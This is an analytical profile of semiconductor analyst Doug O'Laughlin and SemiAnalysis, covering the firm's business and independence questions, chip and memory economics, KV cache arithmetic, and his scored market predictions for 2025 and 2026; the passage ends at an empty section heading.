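# Doug O'Laughlin: Fabricated Knowledge and the leadership of SemiAnalysis

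## From newsletter author to president of SemiAnalysis

Doug O'Laughlin writes about the semiconductor industry, especially who makes money in it. He writes the Substack newsletter *Fabricated Knowledge* and is president of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI data centres. Dylan Patel founded SemiAnalysis in 2020 and is still its chief executive.

People who follow AI read O'Laughlin because the supply of chips limits how much AI anyone can train or sell, and because he analyses that supply as an investor would. TBPN, a live technology talk show, interviewed him about Nvidia's supply constraints and the largest cloud companies' capital spending on data centres and chips. He also uses AI heavily himself. In February 2026 he spent two hours on the Latent Space podcast episode *Claude Code for Finance + The Global Memory Shortage*, discussing memory chips and Claude Code,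 Anthropic's programming agent, which he uses for his work at SemiAnalysis. He had calculated that Claude Code was writing around 4% of the code on GitHub, and he expected the share to reach 25 to 50%.

### From value investing to chips

O'Laughlin came to chips from value investing, the practice of buying shares that look cheap against what a company earns or owns. A nickname from that time, "mule", survives. One chapter of the Latent Space episode is titled "From Value Mule to Semis", and he still appeared on Substack as "Doug (mule)" when the industry blogger Paul McLellan (2022) recommended the newsletter in *Who to Read on Semiconductors*.

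The podcast's next chapter covers the end of Moore's law, which apparently drew him in. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and for decades that doubling made computing cheaper almost automatically. In *The Rising Tide of Semiconductor Cost*, which the trade site SemiWiki reprinted in February 2022, O'Laughlin argued that this rule was breaking down, along with many of the industry's assumptions. The subject probably appeals to investors because, if computing no longer gets cheaper automatically, customers have to pay some company to make it cheaper, and a careful reader might work out which one.

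Without an engineering background, O'Laughlin learned about semiconductors by studying their history, as he described in ChinaTalk's *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, an interview about how outsiders learn the field. Nobody can picture all the billions of parts in a modern chip, but early chips had few enough transistors for a person to follow the whole design, and much of what came later is the same device made smaller. He said he finally understood chip testing after reading a book on the history of Teradyne, which makes testing machines.

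In the same interview, O'Laughlin said that for routine posts he applies a "medium-level understanding" of the technology to the economics of the companies and publishes. He thinks talking to engineers adds little to these posts, but he has needed their help with his long technical primers. After reading a textbook on metrology (the measurement of a chip's features during manufacture), he felt that he had understood nothing and needed an engineer to explain basics such as what a backscattered electron is. His own expertise is therefore in how technical changes affect a company's costs and sales, and he learns the physics second-hand. This seems reasonable for a financial writer, but it means that his claims about what engineers will achieve by a given date deserve more checking than his claims about margins.

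### *Fabricated Knowledge*

The newsletter was running by January 2022, when SemiWiki reprinted its account of how outsiders took over the French materials company Soitec. It probably began around the start of 2021, based on the 283 issues and weekly schedule listed in Reletter's *Fabricated Knowledge*, a directory entry from June 2026. This estimate is rough because O'Laughlin no longer publishes weekly; the two newest issues in the entry were two and three months old.

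In January 2025 the newsletter had more than 58,000 free subscribers and more than 1,000 paying ones, according to the *Fabricated Knowledge* page on SideStack, which lists Substack publications. A subscription cost $50 a month or $400 a year. At the annual price, 1,000 subscribers would bring in $400,000 a year, which is a good living for one writer but far less than SemiAnalysis now earns.

Subscribers get primers, such as one on the history of chip packaging, and company stories, such as one about Soitec. Earnings notes cover a week of quarterly results, and one from May 2024 discusses more than ten companies, including Texas Instruments, Intel and makers of chip-factory machines. O'Laughlin also writes an outlook for each year, and in early 2026 he published a long comparison between AI spending and the building of the railways. He told ChinaTalk that the pieces he is proudest of tend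 to do worst. He estimated that a nuanced article on Cloudflare and the fees for moving data out of a cloud lost 90% of his readers, while a piece he wrote quickly, in two days, did extremely well.

In June 2023, before he joined a research firm, O'Laughlin also began selling research through Smartkarma, a marketplace for investment analysis. His profile there, *Douglas O'Laughlin*, describes him as an "equity long-short" specialist, someone who looks for shares to bet against as well as shares to buy. His notes carry the label "bullish" or "bearish".

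### President, beside a founder who is also chief analyst

The exact date of his move is hard to establish, but two pages narrow it down. In a joint interview published on 14 November 2024, he and Patel, the firm's founder, discussed the AI supply chain and "big plans for SemiAnalysis", according to Stratechery's archive page *SemiAnalysis*. ChinaFile's contributor page *Doug O’Laughlin* (2025), last updated on 13 June 2025, gives his title as president. He still held the post in August 2026, according to the firm's biography of him.

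That biography, SemiAnalysis' *Doug O'Laughlin*, describes his work as shaping the firm's strategy and building up its "core research", which is also the name of a product. SemiAnalysis' *Core Research* offers weekly and occasional reports to subscribers who are "putting capital to work", and explains the consequences for particular shares and suppliers. It is separate from the public newsletter and the firm's data models. If the biography means that product, O'Laughlin looks after the part of the business closest to his former work as a stock-picker.

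SemiAnalysis' *Dylan Patel* lists Patel as founder, chief executive and chief analyst. His background is quite different from O'Laughlin's. In a June 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, he recalled moderating online computer hardware forums from the age of 12, then working for two years as an analyst at a small firm that modelled financial risk. He published the first two SemiAnalysis posts on his 24th birthday, after an opponent in an online argument had revealed his identity. For several years he had no fixed home and went to more than 40 industry conferences a year. He and O'Laughlin share bylines on some articles, including one on how OpenAI might sell advertising around GPT-5. O'Laughlin's other credits at the firm include pieces on Intel's decline, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek and Huawei's AI systems.

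### What the firm sells

SemiAnalysis began as a blog, and its newsletter is now its most visible part. In April 2026 the newsletter had over 250,000 subscribers, most of them on the free tier, and full access cost $500 a year. Those figures come from Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026), a Chinese financial outlet's retelling of a profile in The Information. The firm earns more from selling research and data to technology companies, start-ups and investment firms. Revenue had been $20 million a year earlier, and the firm expected more than $100 million for 2026. Patel joked and would not confirm the $100 million figure when a Sequoia partner asked him about it in June.

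SemiAnalysis's main products for institutions are regularly updated spreadsheets of the AI industry. SemiAnalysis sells one that forecasts shipments of accelerators, the chips built for AI's parallel arithmetic, to more than 60 customers. Another tracks over 6,500 data-centre structures and the power each draws. A third estimates what it costs to serve a model's answers and how much new hardware the resulting revenue will require. Clients can also hire the firm for consulting, by the hour or on retainer, and for technical checks before an investment. The firm had 85 staff in 11 countries in April, and Patel put the number at 90 in June. Engineers and former hedge-fund employees each made up a large part of the staff.

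### Independence

SemiAnalysis' *Bridging the Gap Between Business and the World's Most Important Industry* introduces the newsletter as independent research, but the firm often writes about its own customers. Nvidia buys its research, and Patel says every major company does. A newspaper keeps its reporters away from its advertising staff, and a consultancy rarely criticises a client in public, but SemiAnalysis does both reporting and consulting.

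Its benchmark, InferenceX, raises a similar problem, because Google and Amazon are contributing to a test in which their own chips will compete. InferenceX measures how well different chips handle inference, the running of a trained model to answer requests. A machine can produce more in total by serving many users at once, but each user then gets a slower response. In an example Patel made up for Sequoia, a machine produces 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second when it serves a hundred users at 10 tokens a second each, but only 250 when it serves one user as fast as it can. InferenceX plots this trade-off daily for about 15 types of chip. Patel said companies had donated over $50 million of hardware for this, and that the figure would pass $100 million once Google's and Amazon's chips were running. He named CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI as contributors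 of computing power, so they may be providing free use of servers rather than giving them away.

Patel's best defence is that the firm publishes all the results with the settings that produced them. A company that thinks its chip did badly can rerun the test, if it has the machines. Plotting the full curve also stops a vendor from comparing its own best point with a rival's poor one. Publication does less to address concerns about which models are tested and how much each chip is tuned, both of which depend heavily on the suppliers' cooperation.

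Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised InferenceX at the company's developer conference in March 2026 and, by Patel's account, spent five minutes on the slide about it. Several days later Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's forthcoming Rubin chips. In The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, he cited the note as evidence of independence and said that Nvidia had once briefly barred him from its events over a leak. This is decent evidence that Nvidia can't buy his silence, but the harder questions concern smaller companies in which Patel has invested his own money.

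Wallstreetcn reported that Patel holds shares in roughly 20 start-ups, including Thinking Machines Lab, the AI company that Mira Murati founded. He also raised money from investors for Fluidstack, a cloud provider that SemiAnalysis rates "Gold" in its ranking. A former employee, Wei Zhou, alleges in a lawsuit that Patel asked him to put internal information about Fluidstack into research reports and fired him when he refused. Patel says in a counterclaim that he fired Zhou because of his conduct at work. Neither would comment, and the allegation is unproven. Patel points out that Prime Intellect, another company he has invested in, was rated only "Bronze". Several worried clients called to ask how the firm handles their information, and SemiAnalysis planned to commission an outside report to reassure them.

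The Information reported in April 2026 that Patel hoped to move into venture capital. On 29 July, an entity named SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US securities regulator, claiming the two exemptions that private investment funds normally use, according to Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026). If the fund belongs to SemiAnalysis, as its name suggests, the conflict of interest now extends beyond Patel's personal investments, and O'Laughlin is president of a company with a financial stake in the industry it covers.

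The firm responds to all this with a compliance programme. According to SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies*, an outside specialist helps run the programme, and the firm monitors employees' personal accounts and restricts their trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities and in any company featured prominently in a recent or planned article. Another copy of the page, SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* (sic), adds that every trade needs approval in advance. Patel's remark to Sequoia that he would buy SpaceX shares at the flotation "if I could buy stocks" is consistent with these restrictions. The firm issues no buy or sell ratings or target prices. A licensed supervisory analyst reviews the research for institutions before publication, but does not review the newsletter.

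The published policy places serious restrictions on publicly traded shares but does not mention stakes in private companies, which are what Patel holds. The restrictions apply to O'Laughlin as they do to other staff, and neither his biography nor the policy pages list any shareholdings for him. The lawsuit, as reported, concerns Patel's conduct, not O'Laughlin's.

SemiAnalysis also has an incentive that no trading rule can remove. It sells research about AI spending, and its revenue has grown about fivefold in a year when that spending soared. This doesn't make its analysts biased in favor of the boom, since hedge funds that can short a stock will pay for bad news too. But the incentive is still relevant when O'Laughlin or anyone else at the firm judges whether the boom can last.

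### The chip supply chain

Most of O'Laughlin's arguments depend on how one part of the supply chain relies on another. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD have no factories, so a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' designs, makes their accelerators. The largest foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. It prints the chips on discs of silicon (wafers) using machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands. The industry calls these machines wafer fabrication equipment, and investors call their makers "semicap" companies. Memory makers, chiefly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the accelerator to get data to it quickly. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and the memory closely enough that they work as one. A cloud company, either a hyperscaler or a newer specialist such as CoreWeave, installs the finished machines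 in a data centre and rents them to an AI laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which uses them to train models and answer users' requests. Some companies do several of these jobs, as Google does by designing its own accelerators (TPUs), running a cloud and training the Gemini models. Much smaller suppliers can delay all of these companies. At a chemicals conference in Japan, Patel met a man whose father had worked in the trade in the 1980s, when the world's only factory for a certain chemical burned down and the price of memory doubled or tripled.

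## Compute scaling: from the chip to the rack

O'Laughlin first published *The Rising Tide of Semiconductor Cost* in November 2021, under his nickname Doug (mule). The subtitle, "It Isn't Transistory", puns on "transitory", the word central bankers were then using for pandemic inflation. O'Laughlin thought prices were rising partly because the industry was losing its ability to make each generation of chips cheaper than the last, not only because of the pandemic. One reader who recommended the piece had seen prices rise 50% in two years and also didn't blame the pandemic for all of the increase.

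### Why smaller stopped meaning cheaper

Gordon Moore's original observation was about cost. O'Laughlin's essay *RIP Gordon Moore*, which ChinaTalk published after Moore's death in March 2023, quotes the 1965 version. Moore observed that the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component was doubling every year, and he predicted that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. The pace later slowed to a doubling every two years.

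The saving depends on the price of a wafer. Suppose a new manufacturing process fits twice as many transistors on a wafer, and the wafer costs 40% more to make. Each transistor then costs 70% of what it did before (1.4 ÷ 2). If the wafer instead costs twice as much, the customer gets smaller transistors but no saving.

That seems to have happened around 2012. Milind Shah of Google found that the usual 30% saving stalled at TSMC's 28-nanometre process, which entered mass production that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) also reports that cost per transistor followed Moore's law fairly well from 2004 to 2012 and then began to level off. O'Laughlin was right about the direction, but he was describing a change that was almost ten years old. Zvi Or-Bach, who ran a chip-stacking company, had presented the same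 finding in 2014.

O'Laughlin blames the end of "planar shrink" and of Dennard scaling. Planar transistors lie flat on the silicon, and for decades engineers improved them mainly by making them smaller. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so a chip could hold more of them without getting hotter. When voltages stopped falling, adding transistors made chips hotter.

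He also thinks Moore's law was a target that chip companies chose to meet and their customers planned around, not a law of nature. His example is Netflix, whose founder Reed Hastings mailed DVDs while waiting for computers and networks to become good enough for streaming video. On this view, the slowdown hurts chipmakers and also the companies that had counted on cheap computing arriving on schedule.

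*Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a study by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, finds that cost per transistor now rises at the newest processes, but that AI has given chipmakers a new economic reason to keep shrinking transistors. Buyers will pay more per transistor if the finished accelerator does enough extra work. O'Laughlin had hoped for something like this in 2023, when he wrote that Moore's "spirit" survived in a set of techniques called "More than Moore". These include specialised chips, which he had been following since at least 2020, when he wrote about Google and Amazon designing their own processors. Of these techniques, packaging matters most to his later work.

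### Packaging, then the rack

A chip's package used to be little more than a protective case with metal legs. In the packaging primer that SemiWiki reprinted in March 2022, O'Laughlin argued that packaging had become strategic, and he planned to follow it with studies of Teradyne, FormFactor, Advantest and Camtek. The example that matters for AI is CoWoS, TSMC's method for joining processors to memory. TSMC places the separate pieces of silicon (dies) side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring, and mounts the interposer on the package's base. The interposer can carry far more connections than a circuit board, and each one is short, so data moves faster and with less energy.

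A lithography machine can print a die of only about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, so designers also use packaging to join several dies into a larger processor. Before Nvidia released its Rubin accelerator, SemiAnalysis expected it to have two compute dies of the maximum size and two smaller dies for communication. Moving the communication circuits off the main dies could free 20 to 30% of their area for computing. SemiAnalysis estimated that Rubin would be more than three times as fast as its predecessor, the B300. Packaging can't explain the whole gain, because the B300 already had two full-size compute dies. Rubin also moves to a newer TSMC process with smaller transistors, which still improve performance even when they aren't cheaper.

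*The Data Center Is the New Compute Unit* applies the same reasoning to larger machines. According to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Doug O'Laughlin*, a digest of O'Laughlin's essays, he argues that moving memory, processors and connections closer together can benefit a whole rack, just as it benefits a chip package. A rack-scale system is a cabinet of accelerators wired so closely that software can treat it as one computer. Packing them that tightly concentrates the heat, and he regards liquid cooling as one of the main things that make such racks possible. He expects every improvement in the chip to expose another limit in the packaging, wiring, power supply or cooling.

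Nvidia's products have developed as he expected. By 2026 the company was selling five kinds of liquid-cooled rack, according to Creative Strategies' *NVIDIA Is Expanding the AI Factory and Narrowing the Competitive Window*. Its reference design combines more than 1,100 Rubin accelerators with about 1,400 central processors and over 2,500 Groq LPUs, another type of chip. Nvidia would rather sell a full rack than a chip, so its catalogue alone isn't proof that customers need one. The way a model uses memory when it answers a request is better evidence.

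### Prefill, decode and the memory limit

A scaling law, in AI, is a curve fitted to past training runs that relates a model's prediction error (its loss) to the computing power spent on training. A common form is

loss = floor + a ÷ C^b

where C is the computing power and a and b are constants. If b is 0.05, ten times the computing power removes only about 11% of the loss above the floor. The formula doesn't show whether anyone will pay for that improvement. O'Laughlin's *Scaling Laws Meet Economics* supplies the missing condition, in Buteau's summary: a larger model has to be better by enough to cover what it costs to train and to serve.

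For example, a hypothetical laboratory that spends $1 billion on training and earns $5 per million tokens after serving costs must sell 200 trillion tokens to recover the training cost. A larger model usually raises both costs, so the laboratory has to charge more or sell more tokens.

Memory affects the cost of serving a model. O'Laughlin argues that the amount of memory a group of accelerators can share determines which model sizes and context lengths (the amount of text a model can work with at once) make economic sense. He discussed this in two recorded conversations with Val Bercovici of WEKA, a data-storage company. The first, in 2025, covered the two stages of answering a request.

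In the first stage, prefill, the model reads the prompt. It processes many tokens together, so it uses each number fetched from memory in thousands of calculations, and the speed of arithmetic limits how fast it can go. It stores intermediate results for each token in the KV cache so that it won't have to process the prompt again. In the second stage, decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the accelerators must read the model's weights (its learned numbers) and the entire cache, but they do little arithmetic with that data. The speed of reading memory therefore limits decode, and each new token takes longer to produce as the conversation grows.

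The size of the cache is a product of a few numbers, which ByteByteGo's *Why An LLM's Memory Gets Expensive and How to Fix It* lists. Take a model with 80 layers, each storing 8 sets of "keys" and "values" that are 128 numbers long, at 2 bytes per number:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

The first 2 is for the keys and the values. A context of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, takes about 33 GB. This is close to Nvidia's published figure for Meta's Llama 3 70B, which IntuitionLabs gives as about 40 GB for 128,000 tokens.

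Such a model's weights occupy 140 GB. A server with eight 80 GB accelerators has 640 GB, which leaves 500 GB, enough for 15 of these contexts. If the contexts were only 1,000 tokens long, about 1,500 would fit.

The speeds follow from the same figures. Eight of Nvidia's H100 accelerators can together read roughly 27 TB a second. With one user, each token requires reading 173 GB (weights plus one cache), which allows at most about 156 tokens a second. With 15 users, the server reads the weights once but needs all 15 caches, 632 GB in total, so each user gets about 43 tokens a second and the server produces 640. The arithmetic for each round of 15 tokens would take around 1 millisecond, but reading the memory takes 23, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data.

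A rack with 72 accelerators and 13.4 TB of memory would hold about 400 of the long contexts. Most of the increase comes from having more memory, since nine separate eight-accelerator servers built from the same chips would hold about 370. Pooling the memory gains only 10% here because a 140 GB model is small enough to copy nine times without much waste. With 1,200 GB of weights and the same cache per token, the nine servers would hold 72 contexts in total and the rack about 370. O'Laughlin's argument is therefore much stronger for very large models than for mid-sized ones.

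Designers can also shrink the cache. An estimate on the forum LessWrong, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, puts the cache of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, at about 5 KB per token, one sixty-fifth of the figure above. At that rate, 100,000 tokens need half a gigabyte. The same estimate suggests that DeepSeek gave up some quality to make the cache this small. Its choice fits O'Laughlin's claim that hardware shapes model design, but it also means that a memory chip's specification alone doesn't determine the maximum context length.

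### Separate machines and lost caches

Because the two stages need different hardware, a provider can run prefill on machines with plenty of computing power and decode on machines with fast memory, sending the cache from one to the other. O'Laughlin identified this separation as an important trend in 2025. By November of that year, its original designers at the Hao AI Lab (2025) were describing its path from research to production. A talk by the chipmaker Cerebras at QCon San Francisco in November 2026 reported that the largest AI providers now work this way, with up to five times the throughput. Cerebras sells hardware for this purpose, and its throughput figure is a maximum, but the separation did become standard practice among the largest providers.

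His second conversation with Bercovici was about keeping the cache once the model has built it. WEKA's *No Memory, No Margin* (2026) lists Anthropic's prices for long requests to a fast version of its Opus model as $60 per million input tokens, or $6 if the provider still has them in its cache. O'Laughlin checked his own use and found that 70-something percent of his tokens came from the cache. Busy sessions reached 90%, while new ones had a much lower share. At those prices, input costs an average of $19.50 per million tokens when 75% comes from the cache and $11.40 when 90% does.

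Agents make high cache hit rates harder to keep. In WEKA's example, a coordinating program sends out 50 subtasks that share the same instructions and code, which should make nearly all their input reusable. But some subtasks pause for more than five minutes, so the provider deletes their caches to make room for other customers, and the next call must repeat the whole prefill at full price. Bercovici says a server has at most 1 to 2 TB of ordinary memory for storing caches. In the worked example, that holds 30 to 60 long contexts, so one customer with 50 unrelated ones could fill it.

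Bercovici concludes that providers need to move caches to fast storage drives. WEKA sells a product that does this, so he isn't a neutral judge of how badly they need it. He also says that memory shortages push providers to serve models at lower numerical precision than reviewers tested. Providers do have that incentive, because storing every number in one byte instead of two would let the 640 GB server hold 34 long contexts rather than 15. WEKA's article names no provider that has lowered precision without telling customers.

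### The falling cost of serving a model

Cheaper serving lowers the bar that *Scaling Laws Meet Economics* sets for a larger model, and serving costs have fallen steeply. NVIDIA's *What does the inference cost curve look like across model sizes* (2026) reports that running OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B costs one fifteenth as much per token on Blackwell chips as on the previous generation, Hopper, though this is a vendor's figure for a single model. Software also contributed. The Hao AI Lab judged in late 2025 that inference costs had dropped far faster than a Moore's law doubling would explain, and OpenAI halved its own in 2026. In *OpenAI Cut Inference Costs in Half* (2026), Bercovici attributes the reduction to memory and caching, which his company sells.

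Pricing evidence for the memory limit is mixed. According to Epoch AI, a research group, OpenAI doubles its input price and raises its output price by half when a request to its GPT-5.6 models exceeds 272,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. O'Laughlin's reasoning would predict OpenAI's surcharge. Anthropic may charge a flat rate because its cache is smaller or because it lets short requests subsidise long ones. Epoch AI warns that prices needn't follow costs. Overall, the 2026 evidence supports O'Laughlin's account of where serving costs arise better than it supports any firm limit on model size.

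### Coding agents and the demand for tokens

By mid-January 2026 O'Laughlin had turned to the demand side. His *The Death of Software 2.0* calls Claude Code a repeat of the "ChatGPT moment" and an "extinction-level event" for software companies that sell general-purpose tools, across many industries, for people to look at and click on. An agent doesn't need a polished screen and works best with plain text, hence his slogan that the age of the PDF is over and the time of markdown, a simple text format, has begun.

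His analogy is the memory hierarchy, in which a computer keeps a little data in fast, expensive memory and the rest in slower, cheaper storage. In software, the agent's context is presumably the fast memory, and existing business programs are the slower storage. Companies that hold records an agent needs would then have a future, while those whose main asset is a convenient interface would not. "Extinction" is still a strong word, because companies also pay software suppliers to keep systems secure and to take responsibility when something breaks, and an agent that writes code quickly doesn't remove either need.

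The argument implies that software should get cheaper. If an agent can write a tool that a company used to rent, competition should push the tool's price down towards the cost of the tokens needed to write and maintain it, which is also falling. Token bills may not shrink, though, because an agent rereads its context at every step and may start dozens of subtasks. Bercovici told O'Laughlin that AI start-ups now routinely use a trillion tokens, sometimes in a day. At a trillion tokens a day, the imaginary laboratory that had to sell 200 trillion tokens could sell them all to one customer in under seven months. Much of this traffic would be cached input sold at a tenth of the normal price, so the laboratory's margin would be thinner. This usage also requires a lot of memory, which was already in short supply.

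SemiAnalysis's AI spending shows how quickly growth in use can outweigh falling prices. Patel says the firm was spending under $100,000 a year on AI in November 2025 and $11 million by mid-2026. If the second figure is also a yearly rate, it is about $120,000 for each of the firm's 90 employees and roughly a tenth of the revenue the firm expected for the year. Few companies are likely to match that soon. SemiAnalysis sells research and data, which agents can help produce, and its president was an early enthusiast for Claude Code.

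## Chip supply chains: following the shortage

O'Laughlin asks each year which part of the AI supply chain is scarce and which will be scarce next, because whoever makes the scarce part can raise prices. In his *2026 AI & Semiconductor Outlook*, published at the start of that year, he wrote that AI spending had "stepped down the stack" during 2025. The shortage had moved from GPUs to the memory that feeds them data and the optical parts that connect them.

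GPUs soon ran short again, so the shortage had spread through the supply chain more than it had moved. By 25 February 2026, O'Laughlin was telling TBPN about a GPU shortage and naming electric power as the next big constraint.

The optical parts are mainly transceivers, which turn electrical signals into laser light and back so machines can exchange data over distances too long for copper wire. The current generation carries 800 gigabits a second and the next will carry 1.6 terabits. O'Laughlin reported that the lasers for these devices were all on back order, and thought most of the sales were still to come.

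One supplier's results from summer 2026 support him. Applied Optoelectronics had its fifth record quarter in a row and planned to raise capacity from 200,000 to 650,000 units a month by the end of the year, according to *Applied Optoelectronics Q2* from the investor site I/O Fund. The article put demand 20 to 40% above the planned capacity. The company has an incentive to sound optimistic, though, and if its rivals also triple their output, the shortage won't last long.

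### How HBM makes ordinary memory expensive

HBM uses DRAM, the memory in PCs, phones and servers, and is made by the same companies as ordinary DRAM. In his 2024 essay *Why HBM Is the Hottest Thing in Memory*, which Buteau summarises, O'Laughlin wrote that HBM chips take up more silicon, so producing them in volume requires a lot of capital. Memory makers had just come out of a deep downturn and had little to spend. O'Laughlin expected them to spend it on HBM, which could limit the supply of ordinary DRAM and of NAND, the flash memory in storage drives.

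A small loss of supply can raise prices a lot. Suppose memory makers move a tenth of their ordinary DRAM capacity to HBM, and a 10% price rise cuts purchases by only 2%. The price then has to rise by more than half before buyers reduce their purchases by a tenth. New factories take years to build, so in the meantime higher prices have to keep demand within the available supply.

Buyers of phones and PCs are likely to cut back first, since AI companies need so much memory for inference and can pay more for it. O'Laughlin expected higher memory prices to make phones more expensive and reduce the number sold. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* also predicted that memory prices would reduce phone and PC sales in 2026.

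The effect was much larger than professional forecasters had expected. At the end of 2025, TechInsights forecast that chip sales would grow 26% in 2026, and its next forecast was 67% (*CPL Biweekly Update*, 2026). Jarrell's *The Semiconductor Cycle Has Split in Two Amid Massive Revenue Jump* reports that WSTS, the industry's statistics body, projected growth of 90%, to about $1.51 trillion, with memory sales up about 250%. Factories can't produce three and a half times as much memory in a single year, so most of that increase must come from higher prices.

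### The cycle chart

O'Laughlin judges how long a boom has left using what he calls his favourite chart, which plots a company's inventory growth against its revenue growth. In the "recovery" phase, sales improve while companies are still using up old stock. In "expansion", companies rebuild their stocks as sales grow. He becomes cautious when inventory starts to grow faster than revenue.

A chipmaker whose sales grow 40% while its inventory grows 10% is selling nearly everything it makes. If sales growth then drops to 10% and inventory growth rises to 40%, chips are piling up, and the company will probably have to cut prices or output. At the start of 2026, O'Laughlin judged that the memory chip market was in recovery. Inventories were still falling, and he considered it an "okay" time to own memory companies' shares.

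The chart can raise false alarms. While the industry was preparing for Nvidia's GB200 systems, inventory at chip designers grew faster than their revenue, and then sales picked up again. Chips waiting for a product launch look the same on the chart as chips that nobody wants. The chart can also miss a glut, because it covers only suppliers' stocks, and in a shortage worried customers may order more than they need and store the surplus themselves. O'Laughlin adds that the method works poorly for foundries, which rarely build up stocks of wafers the way other chip companies do.

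He also watches for orders that customers can't cancel or return. In the last memory cycle, these became common about nine months before the peak, and he saw them spreading again at the start of 2026. The same gap would put the next peak around autumn 2026, but he expected AI to make this cycle much longer.

### His scorecard for 2025

O'Laughlin graded his previous year's calls in the same outlook and judged the result "okay".

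| Call for 2025 | His grade | Change in share price |
|---|---|---|
| Optics ("most bullish for 2025") | Worked | Lumentum +331%, Tower +128%, Fabrinet +107% |
| HBM | Worked | Micron +228% |
| More moderate returns from AI shares | Worked | Nvidia +35%, after +178% in 2024 |
| Intel, from August | Worked | +75% |
| Smaller picks | Worked | Rambus +72%, SiTime +58%, Monolithic Power +54%, Lattice +31% |
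| Bearish on AMD | Didn't work | +78% |
| "Avoid NAND/HDD" (flash memory and hard drives) | Didn't work | Western Digital +270% |
| Automotive chips would reach bottom | Didn't work | ON Semiconductor −12%, Mobileye −48% |
| "Middle of road" on equipment makers | Didn't work | Lam Research +139%, KLA +93% |

Almost any list of chip shares would have looked good in 2025. The ten largest chip companies gained 46% in market value in the year to mid-December, according to GMT8 Press' *Global Semiconductor Latest Outlook*. The benchmark is rough because it gives the biggest companies the most weight, but Lattice, which O'Laughlin counts as a success, trailed the leaders.

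His other picks did much better. The ten shares he seems to have favoured rose by an average of 95%, or 69% without Lumentum. These figures exclude Nvidia, where he only predicted slower gains, and Intel, which he added in August. However, the four shares he opposed or felt lukewarm about rose by an average of 145%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because a list of failed calls leaves out warnings that proved right. He also chose the entries after the year was over. The original outlook of January 2025, which he wrote with a co-author called Alpha Hunter, presumably covered more than these 16 companies.

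Two of the misses were investment calls that contradicted the better analysis of supply in his own earlier essays. In 2024 he warned that HBM could restrict the supply of NAND, but he then told readers to avoid NAND just before the shortage reached it. In a 2023 essay on Chinese electric cars, which Buteau also summarises, he argued that US restrictions on advanced chips were pushing Chinese companies to build more factories for older ones. Western governments were also subsidising new factories, so he saw a risk of a glut in some automotive components. He still tried to call the bottom in automotive chips for 2025, and later cited Chinese competition as a reason the market was so hard.

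### Five predictions for 2026

O'Laughlin ended the outlook with five predictions:

1. Spending on wafer fabrication equipment would grow 30 to 40% in the twelve months from July 2026, compared with the twelve months before.
2. Foundries would become the next bottleneck because TSMC was refusing to add capacity. TSMC would have an excellent year, and perhaps Intel's foundry business and Samsung would too.
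3. Memory would stay strong all year, with "pricing relief" in the second half as companies added capacity in 2027.
4. There would be one or two violent corrections, with a fall of 20% in some group of chip shares, most likely memory.
5. He declined to make a call on automotive chips, "which means it likely bottoms".

O'Laughlin's equipment forecast looks too high, though the twelve months it covers run until June 2027. In July 2026 the industry association SEMI (2026) forecast that equipment sales would grow 23.2% that year, to a record $165.9 billion, and reach $229 billion in 2028. If sales grow steadily from 2026 to 2028, growth over O'Laughlin's period would be about 20%. SEMI's total includes machines for testing and packaging, so the comparison isn't exact, and orders could still speed up. He was right that equipment makers were heading for a record. In 2025 their shares had risen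 mostly because investors paid more for each dollar of expected profit, and in 2026 sales began to catch up.

His foundry prediction is hard to reconcile with his equipment prediction. TSMC is one of the largest buyers of chipmaking equipment, so if it refused to expand, memory makers and TSMC's rivals would have to account for most of a record rise in spending. That is possible, given how much memory makers were earning. There is also decent evidence that TSMC's capacity was scarce. The newsletter D2D argued that further gains for Nvidia depended largely on getting a bigger share of TSMC's production. O'Laughlin probably identified the right constraint, but Patel expected it later, telling TBPN in February 2026 that the TSMC bottleneck would return in 2027.

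They differed more sharply over memory. In mid-2026, when O'Laughlin's forecast implied that prices would soon ease, Patel said they would rise two to three times further. O'Laughlin's "relief" could just mean that prices rise more slowly, which would make his prediction easier to meet. Patel's view still fits the mechanism better. If the new capacity arrives in 2027, prices can ease in 2026 only if customers buy less or start to wait for the new supply, and AI companies showed little sign of doing either. The WSTS forecast of 250% growth in memory sales supports the first half of O'Laughlin's prediction, that memory would stay strong. But it covers the whole year, so it can't show whether prices eased towards the end.

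Predicting a 20% correction reveals little about his judgement because chip shares are so volatile. In a simple random-walk model, a group of shares with annual volatility of 50% falls at least that far from a peak in nearly every year, even when it is rising strongly. The prediction would have been more useful with a date, or a cause that readers could check. His suggestion that memory would fall in the second half came closest to providing these.

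O'Laughlin's call on automotive chips is hard to score because he was half joking. WSTS expected sales of analog chips, which carmakers use heavily, to grow 10% in 2026, and sales of sensors and optoelectronics to grow 3%. According to a mid-2026 SemiWiki article, however, these types of chip had "all yet to recover". Both can be true if sales have stopped falling but remain low, and that would count as a bottom. O'Laughlin had a good explanation for the weak rebound, which was that analog companies never cleared out the stock they built up around 2022, so customers didn't have to rush back when demand improved.

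### Intel and the dependence on Taiwan

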